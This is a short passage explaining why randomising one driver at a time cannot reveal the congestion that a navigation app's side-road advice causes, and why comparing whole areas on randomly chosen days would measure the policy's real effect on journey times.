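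Randomising one driver at a time would not reveal this. As long as few drivers were sent down the side road, they would arrive sooner than the others, so the advice would look good. The 0.6 seconds that each car added would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. To measure the effect of the app's policy, the company would have to change the advice for everyone in an area at once, for example by using the new model on randomly chosen days, and compare the average journey time of all drivers.
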